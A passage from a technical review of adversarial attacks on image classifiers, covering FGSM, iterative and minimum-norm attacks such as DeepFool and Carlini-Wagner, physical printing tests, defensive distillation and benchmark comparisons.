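An untargeted attack should make the sum as large as possible. An ℓ∞ budget of ε lets every δ_i take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the other entries are, so an attacker can maximise each term separately. The term g_i δ_i is largest when δ_i has size ε and the same sign as g_i, which makes the term equal to ε|g_i|. Therefore

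δ = ε sign(g), with a predicted gain in loss of ε Σ_i |g_i| = ε‖g‖₁.

The sign is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one, and 0 for zero. A pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as a pixel with a large one, because changing one pixel does not reduce how much the others can change.

In the ℓ2 norm the pixels share one budget, since the squares of all the changes must add up to no more than ε². The sum is then largest when δ points along the gradient itself:

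δ = ε g/‖g‖₂, with a predicted gain of ε‖g‖₂.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) includes this step among the one-step attacks it compares. The ℓ1 norm limits the total change across all pixels, so the best step puts the whole change ε into the pixel with the largest gradient and raises the loss, to first order, by ε times that gradient's size. The ℓ0 norm limits only how many pixels change, so there is no best step without a second limit on how far each pixel can move.

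In the four-input example, the gradient of the margin is w = (2, −1, −3, 1), whose ℓ1 norm is 7. A signed step toward the target therefore takes the margin from −1 to −1 + 7ε. With ε = 0.1 the margin reaches −0.3 and the attack fails. With ε = 0.15 it reaches 0.05, and the target wins with a probability of 0.51. The same ε buys much less in the other norms:

| Norm of the budget (ε = 0.15) | Best δ | Gain in margin | Margin |
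|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.15, −0.15, −0.15, 0.15) | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| ℓ2 | (0.077, −0.039, −0.116, 0.039) | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| ℓ1 | (0, 0, −0.15, 0) | 0.45 | −0.55 |

The signed step in the first row has an ℓ2 norm of 0.3 and an ℓ1 norm of 0.6, far more than the budgets in the other two rows allow.

The ℓ∞ result requires taking the sign of the gradient. Scaling the gradient until its largest entry equals ε also keeps every change within the budget, and Kurakin and colleagues tried that variant. In the example, it gives δ = (0.10, −0.05, −0.15, 0.05) and a margin of −0.25, so the attack fails at a budget where the signed step succeeds. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) omits the sign from the FGSM formula. The size of the resulting perturbation would depend on the size of the gradient, and in the example its largest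 change at ε = 0.15 would be 0.33, which exceeds the budget.

The targeted form lowers the loss on the target class t, so its sign is reversed:

δ = −ε sign(∇_x L(x, t)).

With only two classes, the targeted and untargeted steps are identical, because raising the loss on one class lowers the loss on the other, and taking the sign of the gradient removes any difference in size. With many classes, the two steps usually differ.

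### FGSM as the first step of training

FGSM is one training step on an additive adjustment layer. The layer starts at δ = 0, the backward pass computes the input gradient, and the update changes each entry by the learning rate ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Plain gradient descent would multiply ε by the gradient itself. Because FGSM uses only the sign, a small gradient does not shrink the step, so FGSM avoids the slow start of the untargeted run on the pig photograph.

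A programmer can get almost the same step from a standard optimiser. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, published their algorithm in the same year as FGSM. Adam keeps two running averages for each trainable number, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Both averages start at zero, so the algorithm corrects them for their missing history. After one step, the corrected averages are exactly g_i and g_i², where g is now the gradient of whatever loss the optimiser minimises. With a learning rate of ε, the first update is

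δ_i = −ε g_i/(|g_i| + 10⁻⁸).

The small constant prevents division by zero. When g_i is much larger than 10⁻⁸, the fraction is almost 1 or −1 and the update is the targeted FGSM step. At |g_i| = 10⁻⁸, the update is half that size. The University of Toronto loop uses Adam with a learning rate of 0.01, so its first pass moves nearly every noise value by 0.01, although the random start and the weight decay also affect the direction.

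Adam's updates resemble signed gradient steps less from the second step on, because Adam averages each new gradient with earlier ones. If a pixel's gradient keeps its size but reverses its sign between the first two steps, a second signed step would move the pixel all the way back. With Kingma and Ba's default settings, Adam moves it back by only about a twentieth of that distance, because the old gradient nearly cancels the new one in the running average.

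### Error rates after one step

Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known example is a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labels differently after one signed gradient step. The step size, ε = 0.007, corresponds to the smallest brightness difference that an 8-bit image can store.

They also measured error rates on whole test sets. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, a softmax classifier with no hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 79.3% in its wrong answers. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% at ε = 0.1, with an average confidence of 96.6%. The CIFAR-10 pixel values had a standard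 deviation of about 0.5 after preprocessing, so each change was about a fifth of a standard deviation.

The MNIST budget lets each pixel change by up to 64 grey levels out of 255, which anyone can see. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that each pixel in these images records little more than ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered digits easily. Szegedy and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of different networks to zero with an average distortion of about 0.06, roughly a quarter as much. FGSM's speed therefore seems to come with larger changes and some failures.

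### The argument from many small changes

Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples lie in scattered, improbable pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. They started with a linear score w·x. If its n weights have an average magnitude of w̄, the signed step changes the score by ε n w̄. The limit on each pixel's change stays at ε, but the change in the score grows with n, so many changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score.

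A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight had a magnitude of 0.01, a signed step of one grey level (1/255) would change the score by 5.9. If the signs were random, most of the contributions would cancel and the typical change would be about 0.015. The ratio between the two changes is the square root of the number of values, or about 388. This explains why random noise is much less harmful than a computed perturbation of the same size.

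Goodfellow and colleagues extended the argument to deep networks by pointing out that designers choose nearly linear components because they are easier to train. The common ReLU unit, for example, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. If networks are nearly linear, an attack derived from a linear approximation should work on them, and the error rates above fit that prediction. When they varied ε along the FGSM direction for one MNIST digit, the logits changed in almost straight segments and the wrong label stayed the same over a wide range, which suggests that the misclassified region was not a small pocket.

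Goodfellow and colleagues used the same idea to explain transfer. If networks trained on the same task all resemble one linear classifier, they should make similar mistakes. They computed perturbations for a deep maxout network and gave the altered digits to two shallow models, a linear softmax classifier and a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular points. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier both misclassified a digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and radial basis function networks, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that linearity did not explain every shared mistake.

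Under direct attack, the radial basis function network misclassified 55.4% of the FGSM digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. This supports the view that linear units cause the excessive confidence. It is weaker support for the view that they cause the errors, since more than half of the answers were still wrong.

### Objections to the linear explanation

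Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the original score w·x also grows with n if the typical weights and pixel values stay the same, so the change in the score remains a constant fraction of the score. They tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and training a linear support vector machine at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Raising the error rate to 99% took a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread over the pixels, these are almost equal, at 0.16 and 0.155.

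More pixels therefore do not always make a classifier easier to fool. But the enlarged images contain the same digits, so the difference between the classes grows with the number of pixels. The test does not cover problems where the extra inputs carry little information about the class and the perturbation's effect could grow faster than the score.

Their second objection uses two artificial classes of images. Each image has random noise in its left half, and its right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine learned to ignore the noise and weight the right half evenly. Moving an image along the gradient to the decision boundary turned the right half grey, which a person would also place between the two classes. The result was therefore not an adversarial example, even though the classifier was linear and the images had 10,000 dimensions. This contradicts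 Goodfellow and colleagues' strongest claim, that linear behaviour in high dimensions is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, but not their more cautious claim that a linear model can have them.

Tanay and Griffin proposed that the position of the boundary matters more. Images occupy only a thin part of the space of possible inputs, and a boundary can separate the classes correctly within that part while running very close to it. Suppose each input has two coordinates, x₁, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and x₂, which is always 0. The scores x₁ and x₁ + 10x₂ classify every such example identically, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. With the first score, an attacker must change x₁ by more than 1 to flip the label. With the second, whose boundary is tilted toward the data, changing x₂ by slightly more than 0.1 is enough.

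The effect persists even though real data vary a little in almost every direction. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the variance in the direction of tilt is a millionth of the variance across the boundary. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees then changes the labels assigned to only 0.2% of the data. If the tilt is away from the line joining the two class averages, it also reduces the boundary's distance from those averages to about a sixth.

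They found such tilting in trained classifiers when they weakened regularisation (training penalties such as weight decay). In a classifier that separated 3s from 7s, strong regularisation kept the weights close to the difference between the two digits' average images. Weak regularisation turned the weights almost at right angles to that difference, made the perturbations needed to fool the classifier smaller and more like noise, and raised the test error. An intermediate strength gave the fewest test errors. Tanay and Griffin suspected that the perturbations that fool deep networks also come from overfitting, but they did not test this. Regularisation no longer prevented the problem once they rescaled the inputs with standard preprocessing.

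Boundary tilting can be consistent with the linear argument, since a tilted linear classifier is still linear. The tilt explains why the weights can be large in directions that hardly matter for the data, and the signed step exploits those weights.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested whether networks are linear over the distance that FGSM covers. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and its gradient changes only where the input crosses from one piece to another. They developed an algorithm that finds every such crossing on a straight line between two inputs, and they found many on the lines from images to their misclassified FGSM versions. On one of their two image datasets, a normally trained network had a median of 1.36 times as many crossings per unit length in the FGSM direction as in a random one, but for a quarter of the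 lines the ratio was 0.99 or less.

Neighbouring pieces can have nearly the same slope, so crossings alone do not refute the linear argument. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the path. The average relative error exceeded 250%. A few images with very small starting gradients could inflate this average, but an error that large is hard to reconcile with a nearly constant gradient. They also found that the path crossed up to five times fewer pieces in networks trained to resist attacks. The more robust networks were therefore more linear, which is the reverse of what one would expect if excessive linearity were the main cause of vulnerability.

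A narrower version of the linear explanation fits all of this evidence. Many small coordinated changes add up, which is why a signed step does much more damage than random noise. The gradient at the original image is often accurate enough to find a harmful direction, as FGSM's error rates show. But high dimension and linearity do not by themselves determine whether a classifier has adversarial examples, and a single gradient approximates the loss poorly over the whole length of a step. The obvious remedy is to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

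### Repeating the step

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did this with what they called the basic iterative method. Starting from δ = 0, each step is

δ ← clip(δ + α sign(∇_x L(x + δ, y)), −ε, ε).

The clip operation replaces any entry of δ above ε with ε and any entry below −ε with −ε. The method also keeps the pixels of x + δ between 0 and 255. Clipping is the projection for an ℓ∞ budget because moving each entry to its nearest allowed value gives the nearest allowed δ. The projected gradient descent that researchers used from 2017 is the same procedure with random starting points.

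Kurakin and colleagues set α to one grey level and ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which is 20 steps when ε is 16. This lets a pixel reach the edge of its allowed range with a few steps to spare, while keeping the amount of computation manageable.

In the four-input example, three steps of 0.05 take the margin to −0.65, −0.30 and then 0.05, the same value that one step of 0.15 reaches. Repetition gains nothing here because the gradient of a linear score is constant, so its signs never change. Repetition helps only when the signs change between steps, so any improvement over FGSM is evidence that the network is not linear over that distance.

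They also introduced a targeted version. ImageNet has many similar classes, and an untargeted attack may merely make a network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. For a more serious error, they chose the class to which the network gives the lowest probability for the original image, and repeated the step toward that class:

δ ← clip(δ − α sign(∇_x L(x + δ, y_LL)), −ε, ε),

where y_LL is the least likely class.

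Kurakin and colleagues published figures in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* for Inception v3 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. On unaltered images, the network's first choice was correct about 78% of the time. Its accuracy under attack was as follows, with ε in grey levels out of 255:

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step toward the least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
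| Repeated steps away from the correct class | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Repeated steps toward the least likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The single step does no better at 16 grey levels than at 4. FGSM has the same weakness, with an error rate that stays between about 63% and 69% from ε = 2 to ε = 32. If the loss were linear, a longer step would always do more damage. Repeated steps toward the least likely class do benefit from a larger budget, leaving almost no correct answers at ε = 16. Repeated steps without a target help much less. These figures count any wrong label as a success, so they do not measure how often the targeted attack reached the class it aimed for.

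### What a single step fails to test

FGSM takes so little computation that it can run at every step of training, which made it practical to train networks on their own adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced a maxout network's error on FGSM digits from 89.4% to 17.9% this way. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on images altered by single steps toward the least likely class. The trained network correctly classified about 74% of images altered by one such step, nearly as many as without an attack. But it correctly classified only 1.5% of images altered by repeated steps toward the least likely class at ε = 16, hardly better than the ordinary network's 0.7%.

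After training on FGSM images, the network classified FGSM images more accurately than unaltered ones, at 86 to 89% compared with 76.6%. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and a single signed step produces a pattern regular enough that a network can learn to infer the label from it. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. The effect disappeared when they used repeated steps or an attack that did not need the correct label. High accuracy on FGSM images can therefore indicate that the network has learned to recognise FGSM.

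Perturbations made in a single step do transfer better to other networks. Kurakin and colleagues computed perturbations at ε = 16 for one copy of Inception v3 and tested the successful ones on another copy trained from different random weights. Between 56% and 58% of the FGSM images fooled the second copy, compared with 41 to 46% for the basic iterative method and 13 to 15% for repeated steps toward the least likely class. This last attack did the most damage to the first copy but transferred least often, perhaps because repeated steps fit the perturbation too closely to one set of weights.

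### Printing the images and photographing them

Up to this point, researchers had fed altered images to the network as exact digital files. Kurakin and colleagues tested whether the perturbations still fool the network after the images are printed and photographed. They printed clean and altered images in pairs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone under ordinary indoor light, and used codes in the corners of each page to crop the pictures automatically. They classified the crops with Inception v3, the network for which they had computed the perturbations. They used 102 images in each setting and did not adjust the perturbations for the printer or the camera.

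| Attack (ε = 16, randomly chosen images) | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photographs of them | Successful attacks undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Repeated steps away from the correct class | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Repeated steps toward the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The last column gives the share of successful attacks that the network classified correctly after the images were printed and photographed. The order of the attacks is reversed from the digital test, with FGSM now the most effective. Photography also lowered accuracy on clean images, to between 71% and 80% in these three settings, so the attacks did not cause all of the remaining errors. At ε = 4, the network correctly classified 75.8% of the photographs of images altered toward the least likely class and 76.8% of the clean photographs, so the attack had almost no effect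 after photography.

Kurakin and colleagues also tested images on which the digital attack had succeeded with at least 80% confidence. Compared with attacks on randomly chosen images, these survived photography better when made with FGSM but worse when made with the iterative method that steps toward the least likely class. Photography undid only 5.1% of the FGSM attacks at ε = 16, but 87.5% of the iterative ones. Kurakin and colleagues inferred that iterative attacks reach high confidence through finely balanced combinations of pixel values, which small distortions disrupt. The results of separate digital tests were consistent with this explanation. Changing brightness or contrast undid few attacks, while blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80 to 90% of the iterative ones.

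With only 102 images per setting, differences of a few percentage points mean little, but the gap between FGSM and the repeated attacks is too large to be chance. In an informal demonstration, printed images also fooled a phone app that ran a different network. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* credits this work, and an attack from about the same time that used printed spectacle frames, with starting the discussion of physical adversarial examples. The spectacle attack made large changes to only the pixels on the frames, whereas Kurakin and colleagues changed every pixel slightly.

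*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated this procedure with budgets from 2 to 16 grey levels, and plain FGSM did worse than before. Printing destroyed the perturbations from both FGSM and projected gradient descent, and the network classified the photographs correctly. Whether perturbations survive printing may therefore depend heavily on the equipment and the images. The paper's remedy was to compute the loss from the network's prediction on the photographed print and backpropagate as though printing had changed nothing. Attacks trained this way reduced accuracy on the photographs to zero in many cases, but worked poorly on the digital files.

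## Searching for the smallest perturbation, 2016 onward

Some attacks, such as FGSM, work within a fixed ε, while others, such as the L-BFGS attack, look for the smallest successful δ. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) calls these fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. A fixed-budget attack does not minimise δ, so it usually changes an image far more than necessary. In tests on ResNet-50 reported in *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* (2019), ten steps of projected gradient descent, with a limit of 16 grey levels per pixel, reached the target class in 94.6% of cases on average, and the average ℓ2 length of δ was 14.2. A minimum-norm attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner always reached the target, with an average length of 0.48.

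### Stepping straight to the boundary

For a linear classifier with two classes, a formula gives the smallest change. The shortest path to the boundary runs along the gradient of the margin m, so

δ = −(m(x)/‖∇m(x)‖₂²) ∇m(x), with length |m(x)|/‖∇m(x)‖₂.

In the four-input network, the margin is −1 and its gradient is (2, −1, −3, 1), whose squared length is 15. The formula gives δ = (0.133, −0.067, −0.200, 0.067). Its length is 0.258, the limit that the L-BFGS search approached as c fell.

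*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies this formula repeatedly to deep networks. The algorithm treats the network as linear around the current image, moves to where that approximation puts the boundary, and recomputes the gradients there, until the label changes. With many classes, it computes the distance to each competing class and moves toward the nearest, so the attack is untargeted. The steps tend to converge on the boundary itself, so the algorithm lengthens the final δ by 2% to cross it.

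DeepFool needs no learning rate, because the margin m and its gradient determine the length of each step. For the ℓ∞ norm, it takes signed steps of size |m|/‖∇m‖₁. Each is an FGSM step with ε chosen to land exactly on the estimated boundary. In the four-input network, this ε is 1/7.

The table shows the average ℓ2 length of δ, as a share of the length of the image, and the time per image.

| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS attack |
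|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (0.11 s) | 1.0 (0.02 s) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1.1 s) | 0.12 (0.18 s) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (0.8 s) | 0.047 (0.08 s) | not run |

DeepFool's perturbations were slightly smaller than those of the L-BFGS attack, and it found them in less than a thirtieth of the time. The comparison with FGSM is less fair because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one ε for all images, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them, so many images received a larger perturbation than they needed. They also measured perturbation size in ℓ2 norm, although FGSM is designed for perturbations limited in ℓ∞ norm.

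"DeepFool: a simple and accurate method to fool deep neural networks" acknowledged that its algorithm does not always find the smallest change. The algorithm stops once the image crosses the boundary, and does not move along the boundary to a point closer to the original image.

### Training the whole image through a tanh

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept the L-BFGS attack's idea of adding a size penalty to a loss, but changed the optimiser, the loss and the way of keeping pixels valid. They minimised

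‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),

where f is a function that is zero or negative only when the network chooses the target.

To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, they trained a number w_i for each pixel value and computed the pixel from it:

x'_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1).

The w_i are the trainable numbers, not the fixed weights of the four-input network. The tanh function turns any real number into one between −1 and 1, so every w gives a valid image and the optimiser can search without constraints on w. The adjustment layer produces the whole image, and δ is the difference between that image and the original.

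The chain rule multiplies the input gradient by the derivative of the pixel with respect to w_i:

½(1 − tanh² w_i) = 2x'_i(1 − x'_i).

This factor is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel, 0.18 for a pixel at 0.1 and 0.02 for a pixel at 0.01. Under plain gradient descent it applies twice, once in the gradient on w_i and once when the change in w_i becomes a change in the pixel, so nearly black and nearly white pixels hardly move. Adam largely removes the first effect because it divides each gradient by its recent size, but the second remains. A fully black pixel would need a w_i of minus infinity, which Carlini and Wagner avoided by using a multiplier slightly larger than ½.

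They compared the tanh layer with two kinds of clipping. Clipping the pixels after each step disturbs optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps, and clipping inside the loss leaves some pixels with no gradient, as in the University of Toronto loop. The tanh layer is convenient, but the differences between the three methods were small, and the choice of loss matters more. With the best loss and random targets on MNIST, the average distortion was 3.47 for the tanh layer, 3.41 for clipping after each step and 4.11 for clipping inside the loss.

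### A loss that stops at the boundary

The loss that Carlini and Wagner chose compares logits:

f(x') = max( max_{i≠t} Z_i(x') − Z_t(x'), −κ ).

Z_i is the logit of class i, and t is the target. The difference in the formula is the negative of the margin. While the margin is below κ, raising it by 1 lowers the loss by 1. Once the margin reaches κ, the loss is constant and only the size penalty still has a gradient, which moves the image back toward the original. The attack therefore settles where the margin is about κ. Setting κ to 0 gives the smallest change, and a higher κ gives a larger margin.

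For the four-input network, the best δ is c/2 times the fixed weights until the margin reaches κ. Increasing c beyond that point does not change δ.

| c | κ | Length of δ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.194 | −0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.258 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.258 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0.516 | 1 |

With the cross-entropy loss, raising c, the loss's weight relative to the size penalty, kept making the perturbation larger, because that loss never reaches its minimum. In a deep network, the value of c matters even with the new loss. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded but made larger changes, because the size penalty then has little effect on the first steps toward the target.

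Carlini and Wagner therefore ran a binary search for the smallest c that works, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. When they compared losses, they allowed 20 rounds of 10,000 Adam steps per image. They also restarted the attack from random points near the image, in case it had settled in a poor local optimum. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers, and rounding can undo changes this small. When it did, they adjusted pixel values one at a time until the attack worked again.

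The other norms needed different penalties. The gradient of the ℓ∞ norm acts only on the largest change, so gradient descent shrinks the change to one pixel while the change to another grows. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by 10% after each success. For ℓ0, they repeatedly ran the ℓ2 attack, froze the pixel that contributed least, and stopped when the attack failed.

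They compared the ℓ2 attack with DeepFool on 1,000 images from each dataset. Both attacks always succeeded. The table gives the average ℓ2 distortion.

| Dataset | DeepFool, any wrong class | Carlini–Wagner, easiest class | Carlini–Wagner, random class | Carlini–Wagner, hardest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 (least likely) |

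To find the easiest class to reach, Carlini and Wagner attacked every wrong class, or a sample of 100 on ImageNet, and kept the smallest perturbation. This takes far more computation than one run of DeepFool, so their results for randomly chosen target classes are better evidence that their attack finds smaller perturbations. Reaching a particular class is harder than reaching any wrong class, yet on MNIST and CIFAR-10 their attack reached random target classes with smaller perturbations than DeepFool's. It was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ℓ2 attacks.

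The advantage over repeated signed steps was smaller in ℓ∞. For random ImageNet targets, the largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.006, compared with 0.01 for repeated signed steps, which succeeded 99% of the time. FGSM reached the target only 2% of the time, even with the best ε for each image.

### Why the loss should use logits

Carlini and Wagner tested seven losses, including a margin between logits and the same margin between probabilities. With the tanh layer and random targets on MNIST, the logit version always succeeded, while the probability version succeeded only 44% of the time.

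The cause is a flat region like the one Biggio and colleagues' attack ran into. The derivative of the target's probability with respect to its own logit, p_t(1 − p_t), is almost zero while the network is confident in another class. Only a very large c can outweigh the size penalty there, but the same c is far too large once the probability starts to rise. For one probability-based loss, the average c was a million. The logit margin avoids this problem because its derivative is always 1 for the target and −1 for the strongest competitor.

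Cross-entropy also succeeded every time, but with about 25% more distortion than the logit margin. Carlini and Wagner gave the same explanation, a tiny gradient at the original image. That explanation does not fit the usual targeted cross-entropy, −log p_t, whose derivative with respect to the target's logit starts close to −1. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, showed that when the network is confident in a class other than the target, the gradient of this loss is nearly the difference between that class's logit gradient and the target's, which is also the gradient of the logit margin. The cross-entropy gradient vanishes later, when the target has nearly all the probability, so it no longer helps an attacker who wants the target to win by a wide margin.

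Ozbulak and colleagues also compared the losses on 1,000 ImageNet images, using steps of equal total size. Cross-entropy took an average of 55 steps to reach the target class, the logit margin 95 and the sign of the cross-entropy gradient 116. The logit margin took only about 3% more computing time than the fastest loss, so the Carlini–Wagner attack is slow because of its long search, not its loss. These results do not contradict Carlini and Wagner's finding that the logit margin gives smaller changes, because Ozbulak and colleagues counted steps to the first success, whereas Carlini and Wagner measured distances after a full search over c.

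### Defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner built their attack partly to test defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and others had proposed as a way to protect any neural network. The defence changes the softmax function by dividing every logit by a number T, the temperature:

p_j = exp(z_j/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_k/T)).

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The procedure has four steps:

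1. Train a network with a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image at that temperature.
3. Train a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, with those probabilities as labels.
4. Put the second network into service with T = 1.

Defensive distillation was meant to prevent overfitting, and so remove adversarial examples, by training a network on more detailed labels. According to Carlini and Wagner, in the original tests on MNIST an attack's success rate fell from 91% at a distillation temperature of T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

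The protection came from changing the temperature after training. During training the logits are divided by 100, so the network must make them about 100 times as large to give confident answers. The division is removed when the network is put into use, but the logits stay large. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the logits for each image and found an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

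Such logits exceed the precision of 32-bit arithmetic. A probability rounds to exactly 1 when its logit leads the others by roughly 17, so the true-class derivative p_y − 1 becomes 0. A probability rounds to exactly 0 when its logit trails by about 104, so the derivative p_t(1 − p_t) also becomes 0. An attack that backpropagates through these rounded probabilities receives no gradient, which is why the L-BFGS attack and DeepFool both failed.

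In theory, the targeted cross-entropy loss should still have a usable gradient, and Katzir and Elovici found that targeted attacks on distilled networks work. The difference may come from how the software computes the loss. Computing it directly from the logits keeps the gradient, but computing a probability first and then taking its logarithm can lose it.

Scaling up the logits does not move the decision boundary. If every weight in the four-input network were 100 times as large, the margin would be −100 and the target's probability about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The shortest change that flips the label would still be 0.258 long, because the margin and its gradient grow by the same factor.

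Carlini and Wagner trained distilled networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at temperature T = 100. The earlier attacks all failed, but theirs succeeded on every image in all three norms. Distillation raised the average ℓ2 distortion for random targets from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. They concluded that distillation adds almost no protection. Although the CIFAR-10 distortion nearly doubled, it would still change each value by less than three grey levels if spread evenly over the image. On MNIST, they varied the temperature from 1 to 100 and found practically no correlation between temperature and distortion (−0.05).

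Dividing the logits by T before the softmax made the L-BFGS attack work again. The same change did not help FGSM, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* uses the term "gradient masking" for defences that hide useful gradients. Several later defences also masked gradients.

Raising the confidence setting κ gave Carlini and Wagner a second way past the defence, without using the distilled network's gradients. They first trained two ordinary MNIST networks on separate halves of the data and computed perturbations for one of them. The share that also fooled the other network rose steadily with κ and approached 100% at κ = 20. When the second network was distilled, transfer reached 100% at κ = 40. This supports the earlier explanation for why Szegedy and colleagues' smallest changes transferred poorly.

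### Comparing attacks at equal cost

New attacks are usually published with comparisons that favour them. Cinà and colleagues tried to make a fair comparison. They tested 102 implementations of 20 untargeted attacks on ordinary and defended image classifiers, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For each image, they used the smallest change found by any attack as the best known answer. Each attack's score is averaged over the networks, and an attack that always matches the best known answer scores 100%.

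In ℓ2, the best score on CIFAR-10 was 92.9%, for DDN, an attack that controls the direction and length of δ separately. DeepFool scored 41% in one software library and 32% in another, about the same as a single gradient step (38%), although it had a large lead over FGSM in 2015. Cinà and colleagues searched for the best ε for each image, so the single-step attack no longer gave easy images a larger perturbation than they needed. The better-scoring version of DeepFool also stopped after about a quarter of the allowed passes.

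The ℓ2 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack did not reach the top five on either dataset, and the ℓ∞ version was among the five worst on CIFAR-10, at 62.5%. However, most implementations run 10,000 steps for each of several values of c, and Cinà and colleagues shortened this to fit the limit. The result shows that the attack is inefficient, but not that the full search finds larger perturbations than its rivals do. The attack is still used as a component of others, such as *DAASH* (2025), which learns how to combine perturbations from several existing attacks.

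APGD, a fixed-budget attack, nearly tied for first place. It is a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, and it also scored 92.9% when Cinà and colleagues ran it with a search for the smallest successful ε. Solving the fixed-budget problem at several values of ε is therefore a good way to solve the minimum-norm problem.

The choice of loss may again have made a large difference. On ImageNet, one library's version of APGD scored 95.9% in ℓ2, while the original code scored 36.2%. The library used a logit-based loss and the original used cross-entropy, but Cinà and colleagues did not test whether the loss alone caused the gap.

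### Several logits at once

DeepFool moves toward one decision boundary at a time. Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, extended the idea to an attack that must meet many conditions at once. Their method, RisingAttacK, makes the network rank K chosen classes first, in a chosen order. With K = 3, it might make the network rank "car", "tree" and "table" as the top three classes for a picture of a cat. With K = 1, it is an ordinary targeted attack.

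The method starts from the Jacobian, a table with one row for each logit and one column for each input value, whose entries are the derivatives of the logits. Near an image x, a small change δ alters the logits by approximately Jδ. The required ranking then becomes a list of linear inequalities, each of which puts one logit above the next:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² subject to Aδ ≤ b.

The matrix A contains differences between rows of the Jacobian, and b contains the current gaps between logits plus a safety margin. RisingAttacK keeps only the most relevant logits. When K = 1, it keeps seven, which gives six inequalities.

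For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, δ still has 150,528 unknowns, which the singular value decomposition reduces to six. It writes A as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V, the right singular vectors, are image-sized patterns at right angles to one another. The singular values in Σ measure how strongly each pattern affects the gaps between logits. A change at right angles to all six patterns would lengthen δ without helping the ranking, so the smallest δ must be a combination of the six. A standard solver finds how much of each to use.

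RisingAttacK then limits the largest 0.5% of the changes, recomputes the Jacobian at the altered image and repeats, usually for 30 or 60 steps. It measures distance from the current image when the priority is to reach the required ranking quickly, and from the original image when there is time to shrink the change.

With one inequality and no safety margin, RisingAttacK takes the same step as DeepFool. In the four-input network, the only pattern lies along the fixed weights, and the result is again a δ of length 0.258. By the chain rule, every plain gradient step on a loss is also a combination of logit gradients. RisingAttacK is new in how it chooses how much of each gradient to use.

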